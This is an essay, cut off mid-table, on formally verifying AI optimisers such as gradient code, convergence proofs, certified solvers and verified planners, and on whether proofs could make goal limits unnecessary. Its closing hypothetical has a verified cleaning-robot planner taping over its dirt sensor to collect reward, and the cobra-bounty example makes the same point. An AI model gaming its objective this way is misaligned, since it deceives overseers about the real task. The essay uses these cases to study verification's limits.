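# Formal verification of AI optimisers as a basis for safety

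## What an optimiser is and what it means to prove one correct

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of candidates for one that scores well on an objective, which is a function that gives each candidate a score. Route planners, timetabling software and the algorithms that train neural networks are all optimisers. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical proof, checked by a machine, that a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. They have used it on compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code, where a single mistake can be very expensive.

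Optimisation produces modern AI systems, and some optimisers are simple enough to prove correct. This raises the hope that, with the right proofs, advanced AI might be safe enough that nobody would need rules limiting the goals it may pursue. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a great deal on what the proofs establish.

### Process, objective and candidates

Textbooks describe an optimisation problem as an objective and a feasible region to search, and the essay *The ground of optimization* does the same. The LessWrong post *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?* (StrivingForLegibility, 2023) adds the search process as a third part, alongside the objective and the set of candidates.

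Fitting a straight line to data is a simple example. The candidates are all the lines y = ax + b, so each is defined by two numbers, a and b. The objective is the sum of the squared vertical distances from the data points to the line, which the statistician wants to minimise. The process can be a long-established formula. The candidate set contains only lines, so it can't include anything unexpected.

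Training a neural network has the same three parts. A candidate is a setting of the network's parameters, which may be many billions of numbers. The objective is a loss, a measure of how badly the network does on its training data. The process is usually some form of gradient descent, which repeatedly works out how the loss changes as each parameter changes and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The difference is that each candidate is itself a program, and a recurrent network (one that feeds its own earlier results back in as input) can implement arbitrary programs, as StrivingForLegibility points out. An engineer who knows only that the result will be some recurrent network therefore knows almost nothing about what it will do.

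The optimiser and the trained model are separate pieces of software, though people often confuse them. The optimiser is the training algorithm. The trained model is the candidate that the optimiser returns, and it is the program that then answers questions or operates a computer.

### Specifications and proofs

A specification is the precise statement that a proof establishes. Writing one is harder than it looks. Suppose a programmer specifies only that a sorting routine's output must be in ascending order. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification. The programmer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and a more careful proof cannot make up for the omission.

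Testing runs a program on some inputs and compares the results with what the tester expected. A routine that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that ran a billion tests a second would need some 10²² years to get through them. A proof avoids the problem by reasoning about an arbitrary input. A finite derivation covers every run, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains, because it establishes a statement that begins "for every input", and no list of runs can do that. (The Π₁ of the title is the logician's label for statements of this kind: for every case, some mechanically checkable property holds.)

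*The ground of optimization* contains a small program that illustrates the difference, though the essay uses it for another purpose. The program looks for the square root of two by gradient descent on the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero exactly when x² is 2. It takes a guess x, computes the slope 4x(x² − 2), subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x, and repeats until the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸. This works from a starting guess of 1. According to the essay, the starting guess can be any number, and a tester who tried 1, 2 and 10 would agree.

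The claim can't be proved as it stands, because it is false for some starting guesses. From 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once and returns 0. From −1 it converges to minus the square root of two. From 100 the first step lands near −3,900, the next step is far larger, and the guesses diverge. To be true, the theorem needs a condition on the starting guess, for example that it lies between 1 and 15. After one step every such guess lies between 1 and 6.2, and from there the guesses approach the square root of two from one side, so the program stops within a billionth of it. Much of the practical value of verification comes from having to find conditions like this one.

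### Proof assistants, soundness and completeness

People also make mistakes in proofs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, gives an example in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013). Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof. The proof contained an error that nobody noticed, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the scheme easily.

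The usual remedy is a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, in which people write their definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small trusted program at its core, called the kernel, checks each step against the rules of the logic. It rejects a bad step no matter who wrote the proof, even if it was an untrustworthy AI. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) build on this property in *Provably safe systems* to argue for having advanced AI do the proving.

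A checked proof also avoids the build-up of error that makes long informal arguments unreliable. If an informal argument has ten thousand steps, each 99.99% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, drew the contrast with checked proofs in a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI reprints. He argued that if the axiom system is consistent, a checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure.

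A verifier is sound if it never passes a program that breaks its specification, and complete if it passes every program that meets its specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier lets bad programs through, while an incomplete one wastes effort on good programs it cannot pass.

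Logicians also call a theory "sound" if it proves only true statements. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* rightly distinguishes this from the soundness of the verifier. A verifier can faithfully implement a theory that proves something false, and a buggy verifier can accept a sequence of steps that isn't a proof even when the theory is sound.

Sometimes an engineer can leave the optimiser unverified and check its answer instead. A completed Sudoku grid may take an hour to find and a minute to check, and the check is valid even if the solver guessed. Computer scientists call such an object a certificate, which means that it is hard to find but easy to check, and that its validity implies the desired property. However, there is often no short certificate for the claim that no other candidate scores higher than the optimiser's answer.

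### A worked proof

The simplest optimiser, argmax, evaluates every candidate in turn and keeps the best so far. It can be written in eight lines of code.

```
best = nothing
top = -infinity
for each c in candidates:
    s = score(c)
    if s > top:
        best = c
        top = s
return best
```

The specification runs as follows. Take any finite list of candidates c₁, …, cₙ with at least one member, and any function *score* that gives each candidate a fixed, finite number. Then the loop halts and returns a candidate b such that

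- b is in the list, and
- score(c) ≤ score(b) for every c in the list.

The loop halts because it makes one pass for each of the n candidates. The standard way to prove the rest is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true after every pass. Here the invariant after k passes, for k from 1 to n, has three clauses: *best* is one of c₁, …, cₖ; *top* equals score(*best*); and none of c₁, …, cₖ scores more than *top*.

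On the first pass, score(c₁) is finite, so it exceeds minus infinity, and the loop sets *best* to c₁ and *top* to score(c₁). All three clauses then hold, because c₁ is the only candidate seen so far.

Now suppose the invariant holds after k passes, and consider pass k + 1, in which s is the score of cₖ₊₁. There are two cases.

If s > *top*, the loop sets *best* to cₖ₊₁ and *top* to s. Then *best* is among the first k + 1 candidates and *top* is its score. Each earlier candidate scored at most the old value of *top*, which is less than s, so none scores above the new value.

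If s ≤ *top*, the loop changes neither *best* nor *top*. *Best* was among the first k candidates, so it is among the first k + 1, and *top* is still its score. The first k candidates score at most *top* by assumption, and cₖ₊₁ does too because its score is s.

So the invariant holds after every pass. After pass n it covers the whole list, which means that *best* is in the list and no candidate in the list scores higher. This is the specification, so the proof is complete.

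Every condition in the specification is needed. Given an empty list, the loop returns "nothing", which is not a candidate. If the scoring function divides zero by zero and produces the special value "not a number", every comparison with that value is false, so the loop skips the candidate. If *score* gives a different number each time it is called, as a noisy simulation might, the clause that *top* equals score(*best*) fails. A mathematician writing a proof on paper might well forget these conditions, but a proof assistant would not accept the step for the first pass through the loop until somebody had added them.

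### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem holds for any scoring function, so it is not evidence that somebody chose the right one. Replacing *score* with its negative leaves the proof unchanged, but the loop then returns the candidate with the lowest original score.

StrivingForLegibility illustrates the danger with the story of the cobra bounty, in which a government pays for dead cobras and people start breeding them. Suppose a program must choose between hunting, which would deliver 300 dead cobras, and breeding, which would deliver 2,000. If the objective is the number of dead cobras delivered, argmax provably returns breeding, even though the government wanted fewer live cobras. Further work on the proof would not find a bug, because the program doesn't have one.

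In the public discussion that followed the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of debates among AI safety researchers, an anonymous questioner hoped for a theorem that an optimiser with good properties exists, for example one that does not, while running, create other optimisers that defeat the original objective. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that a simple version, a function that selects the best possible action given the actual description of the world, does exist. That function is argmax, he said, and having it does not help. The questioner conceded that a lot of the work lies in the mapping from actions to utilities, which the theorem takes as given. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would state the theorem that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would put two strawberries, identical down to the cell, on a plate without destroying the world.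 He said that anyone who could state it would have done 250% of the work of aligning the AI.

The questioner's example still has some force despite this reply. A proof that a system really pursues the objective it was given would be worth having even if the objective were poor, because developers cannot currently count on systems to do that either. But it would be a proof of a different statement from the one about argmax.

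### Goal-directed behaviour

Decision theorists define a rational agent with the same function, where the candidates are actions and an action's score is the expected utility of its consequences. The eight lines above can therefore pick a line of best fit or run an agent that plans its actions in the world. The two uses differ only in their candidates and objective, and the correctness theorem is identical for both.

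Behaviour is goal-directed if it is best predicted by assuming that the system picks actions for their outcomes. A system can optimise without being goal-directed. *The ground of optimization* counts a growing tree as an optimising system because it tends towards a small set of final shapes and recovers when someone cuts off a branch, but it reserves the term "goal-directed agent" for systems such as a robot whose goal is to move a ball to a particular place.

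*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is with respect to a given utility function. The method predicts what a system pursuing that function would do at every level of competence, picks the level that best predicts what the actual system does, and measures how much better that prediction is than a uniform random guess. For example, a mouse at a fork in a maze, with cheese on one side, scores 1 bit if it always goes to the cheese, 0.28 bits if it goes there four times in five, and 0 if it goes there half the time. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because the measure records how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, whether the mouse goes towards the cheese or away from it. The paper acknowledges that one might prefer to give this mouse a negative score.

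Researchers disagree about what such a number means. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it shows that maximising some utility function approximates the behaviour well, but not whether that function is the agent's own. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is awkward for a regulator, since a legal limit needs a test whose result does not depend on who applies it.

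Regulators would need a definition of an optimiser to apply the rules that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the agents' dangerous tendencies. They would also put stringent controls on the resources needed to build such agents. *Position* (2025) would instead regulate AI agents according to the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

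### The argument for relying on proofs

Formal verification looks like an attractive alternative to such rules because it would let developers keep the capable agents. The full argument has five premises.

1. Engineers can prove the optimiser correct.
2. Its correctness carries over to the model it trains, or engineers can verify that model directly.
3. The guarantee survives when the system modifies itself.
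4. The specification captures safety, and so does the world model, meaning the mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
5. The proof is affordable and holds of the system that actually runs.

Therefore limits on goal-directed behaviour are unnecessary.

This strong form of the argument is a reconstruction, though several authors have defended pieces of it. Yudkowsky came fairly close in a December 2008 post, quoted by MIRI, which described a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" as part of the only route to a friendly AI that Yudkowsky could then see. According to MIRI, however, Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in it, and not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. MIRI's own slogan was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and MIRI added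 that without a proof it definitely would not. On this view, proof is necessary, but the reconstructed argument needs it to be sufficient.

Yudkowsky and Soares have since written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On its companion site, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no, and says that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because the people who wrote the proof might be wrong about how the real world works. This objection to the fourth and fifth premises comes from people who want AI development to stop.

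*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from the reconstructed argument. It argues that the objective does not capture what the developer intended, and that the trained model does not reliably satisfy even the objective as written. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper proposes a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, which is roughly the kind of limit the proofs were supposed to make unnecessary.

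Most working proposals are much less ambitious than the strong form. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for proofs that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, that access controls govern which resources a process can read or write, and that limits on smuggling data out are enforced. These theorems are about the controls around the AI, and they could be true and useful whatever its optimiser does. The agenda acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk.

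Even if all five premises are granted, the argument works only if everyone who could build a dangerous agent verifies it. A proof covers only the system it is about, so one laboratory's verified agent does not make a competitor's unverified agent any safer. Making everyone verify their agents would presumably take a rule such as a law, which covers every developer, including those who never prove anything.

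The published view closest to the strong form is StrivingForLegibility's more careful claim that people can be justifiably confident about whether a given piece of optimisation is safe when they understand the process, the objective and the candidate set well enough. Sometimes that understanding takes the form of a theorem that the candidate set contains no unsafe members. StrivingForLegibility expects such a theorem for lines of best fit but rules it out for recurrent networks, because a candidate set that includes arbitrary programs includes harmful ones.

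In the line-fitting case, the correctness of the optimiser contributes very little to this kind of safety, which comes almost entirely from the candidate set. A buggy program might return the wrong line, but it would still return a line, which cannot take over a computer. A badly fitted line can still do harm in use. If a hospital sets doses from one, it may kill a patient. Designers can restrict the candidate set even when nobody fully trusts the objective. A thermostat that chooses between "heater on" and "heater off" does not need to evaluate and reject the option of starting a fire, because that option is not in its candidate set.

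Developers of neural networks gave up that kind of restriction when they chose a candidate set rich enough to contain the abilities they wanted. In principle, they could still prove that a particular network is safe even though the set contains some unsafe programs, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* states explicitly that general impossibility results leave room for such individual proofs. But they would have to prove it of the trained network itself, after training, because a proof that the training algorithm works correctly would not show that the network is safe.

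## What has been proved about training and planning algorithms

The first premise of the argument is that engineers can prove the optimiser correct. For quite a few optimisers they already have. However, people who work on this use "correct" for at least four different properties:

- the code computes the right gradient;
- the algorithm converges, meaning that its guesses approach some target if it runs for long enough;
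- the output is optimal, meaning that no other candidate scores better;
- the run took place as claimed, so that these parameters really did come from that data by that procedure.

Correct gradients, convergence and optimality each need their own proof. Code with correct gradients can still fail to converge, or can converge to a poor answer. The argmax loop was provably optimal because it checked every candidate. No training algorithm can check every setting of a billion parameters, so theorems about training mostly concern gradients and convergence, while optimality theorems mostly concern planners and solvers.

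### Gradients

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the objective, so a mistake in the code that computes the slope affects every step. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the program doesn't crash. The network just trains badly, which can also happen because of noisy data, a poor design or an unlucky choice of settings. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes a fault in Theano, a training library that was then almost ten years old. The loss of one model kept diverging in the middle of training. The developers needed several experiments to agree that they probably had a bug, and they still hadn't found it when the paper was finished.

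The remedy in the paper is to write the program inside a proof assistant, next to a theorem about what the program should compute. One small example is the softplus function, log(1 + eˣ). A programmer enters 1/(1 + eˣ) as its derivative and then tries to prove this right. Lean reduces the claim to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ),

which is false for every x except 0, and the right-hand side is the formula that the programmer should have used. A test at x = 0 would have missed the bug, because both sides equal one half there.

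Certigrad is the full system that Selsam and colleagues built in this way. It trains networks in which some steps draw random numbers. A graph g describes the network. Each node is an operation, the final nodes hold costs, and the loss is the expected sum of those costs over the random draws. One run of the network gives one set of node values X, so the code can only estimate the gradient of the expected loss. The main theorem is that these estimates are unbiased. For every graph g that meets certain conditions, and every parameter setting θ,

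E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)].

The average of what the backpropagation code returns, taken over the random draws, equals the true gradient of the expected loss. The code may be wrong on any one run, but its errors average out to zero. This is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem puts no limit on the size of the errors. A routine that added a million to the true gradient or subtracted a million from it, depending on a coin toss, would satisfy the theorem.

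Some of the conditions on g were found only because the proof failed without them. For instance, every node needs a unique name, and the gradients and integrals in the statement have to exist. The proof also exposed two bugs in a short, simple piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

Selsam and colleagues assumed standard facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals as axioms instead of proving them, which saves a great deal of work but is risky. Their example is the harmless-looking axiom that x/x = 1 for every x. It implies that 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and from 0 = 1 a proof assistant can prove anything, including that a broken program is correct. The axioms in the first draft of Certigrad were unsound because the team had left out conditions on when integrals exist. Repairing them added two conditions to the theorem and required no changes to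 the code.

The theorem is about exact real numbers, which no computer can store. To run the system, the team replaced them with floating-point numbers, which they conceded technically invalidates the specification. They also used Eigen, an unverified C++ library, for the matrix arithmetic. On a small model of handwritten digits, the loss still fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, Google's training library, and each pass through the data took 7% longer than in TensorFlow. The proofs don't slow the program down because they need checking only once.

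George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, cover far more of what developers now use, including the attention layers of language models. Their gradient theorem concerns reverse-mode differentiation, the general form of backpropagation. Let G be a graph of operations on real numbers, x its input, and D⟦G⟧(x) the matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The user supplies a seed, which weights the outputs (for a single loss the seed is just 1). Then

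backprop(G, x, seed) = (D⟦G⟧(x))ᵀ · seed,

provided that each elementary operation in the graph has a correct derivative rule.

The algorithm works backwards from the outputs, applying one rule per operation. When several later operations use the same value, it has to add their contributions. For example, y = x · x uses x twice, and each use contributes x, so the derivative is 2x. A program that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return x, but might still train a network to some extent.

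ReLU, one of the most common operations in neural networks, returns the larger of x and 0 and has no derivative at 0. In this case, TorchLean falls back on a version of the theorem that applies to individual inputs under explicit side conditions, and the code follows a fixed convention at 0.

Floating-point arithmetic is the larger gap. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, so the result can vary too. George and colleagues handle this by using several number systems. They state the gradient theorem over exact real numbers. For execution, they wrote a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic in Lean and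 proved that its core operations give the exact result, rounded, as long as nothing overflows or becomes an infinity or "not a number". That a physical chip behaves like the model is a separate assumption.

The proofs do not cover the fast GPU programs, which are also called kernels but are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. TorchLean gives each program a formal description of what it should compute. Where the program's agreement with that description has been tested but not proved, TorchLean records it as an assumption. This leaves the most heavily optimised code in the trusted base, as Certigrad did with Eigen nine years earlier.

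Running everything in the verified arithmetic is too slow for large models. In one experiment, George and colleagues searched for a neural controller with a stability guarantee. One stage of the search took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds in the Lean model of 32-bit arithmetic, which is roughly 80,000 times slower. At that rate, a one-day training run would take more than two centuries.

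Like the argmax theorem, both gradient theorems hold whatever the objective is, even for a network that somebody is training to write malware.

### Convergence

Correct slopes do not guarantee that the steps approach a minimum. For example, the objective Lx²/2 has slope Lx at x and its minimum at 0. A step of size η takes x to (1 − ηL)x. The guesses approach 0 if η is between 0 and 2/L, but each is further away than the last if η is greater than 2/L.

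Theorems about gradient descent generalise this example. They usually assume smoothness, meaning the slope changes by at most L times the distance moved, and a step size small enough for that L. To prove that gradient descent reaches the global minimum, they also assume convexity, meaning a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph, so there are no false minima. The Lean library Optlib already contains proofs for gradient descent and some related methods, as *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) notes, but it does not cover randomness.

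Both assumptions fail for (x² − 2)², the objective in the search for the square root of two. Its curvature grows without limit, which is why the search diverged when started from 100. It also has a hump at 0, so the search got stuck there.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives rewards and adjusts. Q-learning is one of the oldest methods. It keeps a table with one number q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total future reward after taking a in s. After each action it receives a reward R, observes the next state s′ and makes the update

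q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α(R + γ maxᵦ q(s′, b) − q(s, a)).

Here α is the step size, b ranges over the actions available next, and the discount γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhang proved in Lean that with probability 1 the whole table tends to the optimal values. The theorem needs the following assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- One fixed rule picks the actions throughout. Under that rule every state–action pair can be reached from every other, and the system does not return to them in a rigid cycle.
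- The step size at time t is exactly 1/(t + 2)^ν, for some ν strictly between 2/3 and 1.

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, or the table might never move far enough from a bad starting point, but the sum of their squares must be finite so that the noise dies away. Any ν above 1/2 and up to 1 satisfies both conditions, and Zhang says that the narrower range is an artefact of the proof technique.

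Zhang proved a similar theorem for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a given rule for choosing actions is. This method replaces the table with a weighted sum of features of the state, and the proof assumes that those features are linearly independent. The theorem shows that the weights converge, but the resulting estimates are still wrong if the features are too crude to express the true values.

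These theorems describe behaviour in the limit, so they don't constrain what an algorithm does in its first billion steps. Zhang expects convergence rates to be straightforward to add but had not formalised them. More importantly, the theorems don't cover the usual case in practice, where the rule for choosing actions changes as the program learns. Zhang says the framework would need major changes to handle this case or policy-gradient methods, which adjust the rule directly in the direction of higher reward. Developers train language models with methods from the policy-gradient family, so the reinforcement learning that matters most for advanced AI lacks a formal proof.

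There is still a good case for doing this work, because convergence proofs are easy to get wrong. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose authors later reported in an erratum that one of its major results was entirely wrong.

#### Global optimisation

*A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization* (Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis, 2025) formalises in Lean a general result about algorithms that search for the maximum of a function that may have many false peaks. The result covers any algorithm that samples points one after another, perhaps at random, and chooses each one using only the earlier points and their scores. The functions are Lipschitz, meaning their steepness is limited, and the search space is compact (closed and bounded, for ordinary regions). An algorithm is consistent if, for every such function, the best score it has found tends to the true maximum in probability. The theorem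 is that an algorithm is consistent exactly when, for every such function, its samples eventually come close to every point of the search space.

An algorithm guaranteed to find the highest point of every function must be certain to enter every small ball in the search space eventually. Suppose that on some function f the algorithm has a chance of never entering a certain ball, however long it runs. A second function g can equal f outside the ball and have a tall peak inside it. Until a run enters the ball, the algorithm receives the same scores from f and g, so it behaves the same way on both and has the same chance of missing the peak of g. The argument also applies to an algorithm that uses slopes, because f and g have the same slopes outside the ball.

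Covering the search space with samples is infeasible in high dimensions. Suppose every point in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 must have a sample within 0.1 of it in each coordinate. Each sample covers at most a cube with sides of 0.2, so covering the whole cube takes at least 5ᵈ samples. That is about ten million for d = 10 and about 10⁷⁰ for d = 100, and the search space for a large network has billions of dimensions.

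No practical training algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best parameters for every Lipschitz loss. It might still do well on the losses that arise in practice, since these aren't designed to hide the best parameters. But proving that would require a description of what is special about those losses, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

#### Errors in published proofs

Most convergence theorems have been proved only on paper. In *ProofLoom*, Wang, Li and Yuan (2026) built a system of language-model agents that takes a published algorithm with its theorem and proof and writes a complete Lean version. In November 2025, Zhang had judged that language models could not complete a project of this kind with little human help. ProofLoom formalised 33 algorithms in 490,693 lines of Lean, with no missing steps. It took 22 of them from a textbook by Guanghui Lan and the rest from research papers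 and notes. People use several of these algorithms, such as AMSGrad and Lion, to train neural networks.

The system also found 28 discrepancies in the published sources, some of them misprints and others more serious. They affect 22 of the 33 developments. The original authors had already corrected three of the discrepancies in later versions.

One corollary in Lan's textbook is false as printed, because Lan omitted a factor when specialising a more general theorem. A counterexample is minimising 100x for x between 0 and 1. According to the printed bound, the expected error is at most 57, but the algorithm's actual expected error is about 68.4. The general theorem gives a bound of 103 for the same case, so the counterexample does not contradict it.

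Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for parameters whose neighbours also have low loss. Its theorem assumes that adding random noise of a certain size to the parameters does not reduce the average loss, but the proof uses this assumption for smaller noise. Wang and colleagues give a loss for which the assumption holds at the stated size and fails at the size the proof needs. The loss is 0.4 without noise, and averages about 0.473 with the larger noise and about 0.382 with the smaller noise.

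MARS, another training method, includes a step called clipping, which limits the size of a certain quantity. The proof leaves this step out, so the published theorem was about a slightly different algorithm from the one in the paper.

Wang and colleagues note that a discrepancy does not always make the final theorem false, and they repaired several of the proofs, sometimes by adding an assumption. Still, two thirds of the developments had some problem even though experts had already reviewed this literature, which is a strong argument for machine-checked proofs.

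A machine check doesn't by itself justify trusting a paper's theorem, because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem as stated in Lean, but not that this is the theorem in the paper. ProofLoom leaves that comparison largely to a language model called Judge. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 43 difficult points with and without Judge, and incorrect repairs rose from one to six without it. They acknowledge that repeated errors of judgement could shift a theorem's assumptions or conclusions away from the source. Human reviewers gave ProofLoom's output on 15 of the tasks good average ratings, 6.3 and 6.4 out of 7, but these ratings don't prove that its theorems match the source.

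#### Do the assumptions hold for large networks?

The training loss of almost any network with a hidden layer is not convex. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units can fit the target |x| exactly as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with a weight of 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. Swapping the two units changes the parameters but not the function, so both settings have zero loss. Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss is positive. If the loss were convex, the midpoint of two minima would also be a minimum. Larger networks have far more such swaps.

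Smoothness also fails, at least over the whole parameter space. ReLU units put kinks in the loss, and smooth units don't solve the problem because layers multiply each other's weights. If a network multiplies its input by w and then by v, and should return 1 when given 1, its squared error is (vw − 1)². The curvature in the v direction is 2w², which has no upper limit. A theorem could still apply within a region where the weights stay small, but someone would have to prove that training never leaves it.

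Many of the newer theorems, including those for the methods SPIDER, PAGE and STORM that ProofLoom formalised, do not assume convexity, though they still assume smoothness. They usually prove only that the gradient becomes small, which is true at a good minimum but also at a bad one or at a local maximum.

Step sizes in the theorems typically depend on L and the amount of noise in the gradients, and nobody knows either number for a large network. Developers choose a schedule by experiment and stop when the compute budget runs out. Training still works well in practice, and the convergence theorems don't explain why.

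When the candidate set is small enough, a proof can also give guarantees about the trained model. *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues, 2020) verifies a learner of decision stumps, which are classifiers that compare one number with a cut-off. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for every number up to some unknown cut-off, and the learner uses the largest example labelled "yes" as its cut-off. The resulting stump can be wrong only on numbers between its cut-off and the true one. If the examples are independent, the chance that all n of them miss the band just below the true cut-off that contains 1% of the inputs is 0.99ⁿ. With 459 examples this is below 1%, so the learner has at least a 99% chance of returning a stump that is right at least 99% of the time.

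This theorem is about learned behaviour, and Tristan and colleagues found errors in several published accounts of it while formalising it. The theorem assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the examples and that the learned model is a single number. No comparable theorem covers a large network, which might even be an inner optimiser with its own objective.

### Optimality

Solvers for discrete problems such as timetabling find a provably best answer. Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, separates the claim that an answer with a given score exists from the claim that no better one does. The solver can prove the first by producing the answer, but it has no such object to produce for the second. Often the only evidence is that the solver searched and found nothing better, and a bug in its tens of thousands of lines of heavily optimised C could make that result wrong.

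The remedy is for the solver to log the reasoning by which it ruled out everything better, in a form that a much simpler program can check. The log is then a certificate. VeriPB is a leading format for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1 and the constraints are linear inequalities. A toy problem shows the kind of reasoning involved. Three rooms, A, B and C, have a corridor between each pair, and every corridor needs a camera in the room at one end or the other. Let a, b and c be 1 if the room has a camera and 0 if not. The constraints are

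a + b ≥ 1, b + c ≥ 1, a + c ≥ 1.

Adding the three constraints gives 2a + 2b + 2c ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives a + b + c ≥ 1.5, and because the left side is a whole number, it must be at least 2. Cameras in A and B satisfy all three constraints, so two cameras are optimal. Anyone can check this without knowing how the solver found it.

The checker might have bugs too, so researchers have verified one, called CakePB, with a machine-checked proof. *Certified MaxSAT Preprocessing* (2024) extends CakePB to check programs that simplify a problem before solving it. If CakePB accepts the log and reports that the original and simplified problems have the same optimum, then they do. *PBLean* (2026) brings the checking of VeriPB logs into Lean, but it is slower, taking about 200 seconds on one benchmark that CakePB finished in less than one.

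Certificate checking is well past the demonstration stage. According to Pandey, the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition has an optimisation track that requires certificates in VeriPB format. Pandey applied the same idea, with a different log format, to 121 results about the smallest possible circuits of a certain type. A simple counting argument settled 10 of them, and an independent checker confirmed certificates for the other 111. Checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. The median certificate was 1.1 megabytes, but the largest was 301 megabytes and took over seven minutes to check. The main obstacle was that the checker rejected the logs from Pandey's default solver, so Pandey had to switch to another one.

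A certificate applies to the problem the solver received, which may differ from the user's original problem because users rewrite a problem several times before a solver can accept it. Bentkamp and Avigad's *Verified Optimization (work in progress)* (2021) addresses part of this gap by using Lean to prove that any solution of the rewritten problem yields a solution of the earlier one. *RPX* (2026) does something similar with certificates for a common class of industrial problems. But its guarantee only relates one numerical model to another, and whether the first model matches what somebody asked for in words needs separate validation. Its checker is also unverified.

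#### Verified planners

A planner chooses actions over time whose outcomes may be uncertain. The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability p(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A discount λ below 1 multiplies a reward k steps ahead by λᵏ. A policy assigns an action to each state, and its value is the expected discounted total reward.

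*On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (Vajjha, 2022) describes proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) that two classic planning algorithms converge. These proofs cover the mathematics of the algorithms. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) also presents verified programs that run, and corrects a mistake in a textbook proof. Its planners can handle problems with millions of transitions.

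Value iteration is the simplest of them. It starts with any guess v₀(s) for the value of each state and improves all the guesses in repeated sweeps:

vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + λ Σ p(s′ | s, a) vₖ(s′) ].

The new value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The proof relies on a sweep being a contraction, which means that applying it to any two sets of values shrinks the largest gap between them to at most λ times what it was. It follows that exactly one set of values stays the same under a sweep, that repeated sweeps approach it from any starting point, and that these values are optimal.

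The planner can't go on for ever, so it needs a stopping rule. The usual one takes a tolerance ε and stops when no state's value has changed by as much as

ε(1 − λ)/(2λ)

in the last sweep. Each later sweep would change the values by at most λ times the previous change. All the remaining changes together therefore come to less than ε/2, and the other half of ε allows for the planner choosing its actions by slightly wrong values. The resulting policy is within ε of the best possible from every state.

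Verified arithmetic is slow, so Schäffeler and Abdulaziz let an ordinary, unverified floating-point program do nearly all the sweeps and give the result to the verified program for the last one. This is legitimate because the theorem holds for any starting guess. If the last sweep barely changes the values, they are nearly optimal.

#### A verified planner that covers the sensor

Suppose a company builds a cleaning robot and installs a fully verified planner. The robot earns 10 points for every step in which its dirt sensor reads "clean". It loses 1 point for each step it spends cleaning the floor, which gets dirty again immediately. The robot can also tape over the sensor, which loses it 0.5 points once and makes the sensor read "clean" forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

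| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor uncovered | Clean the floor | 10 − 1 = 9 | Uncovered |
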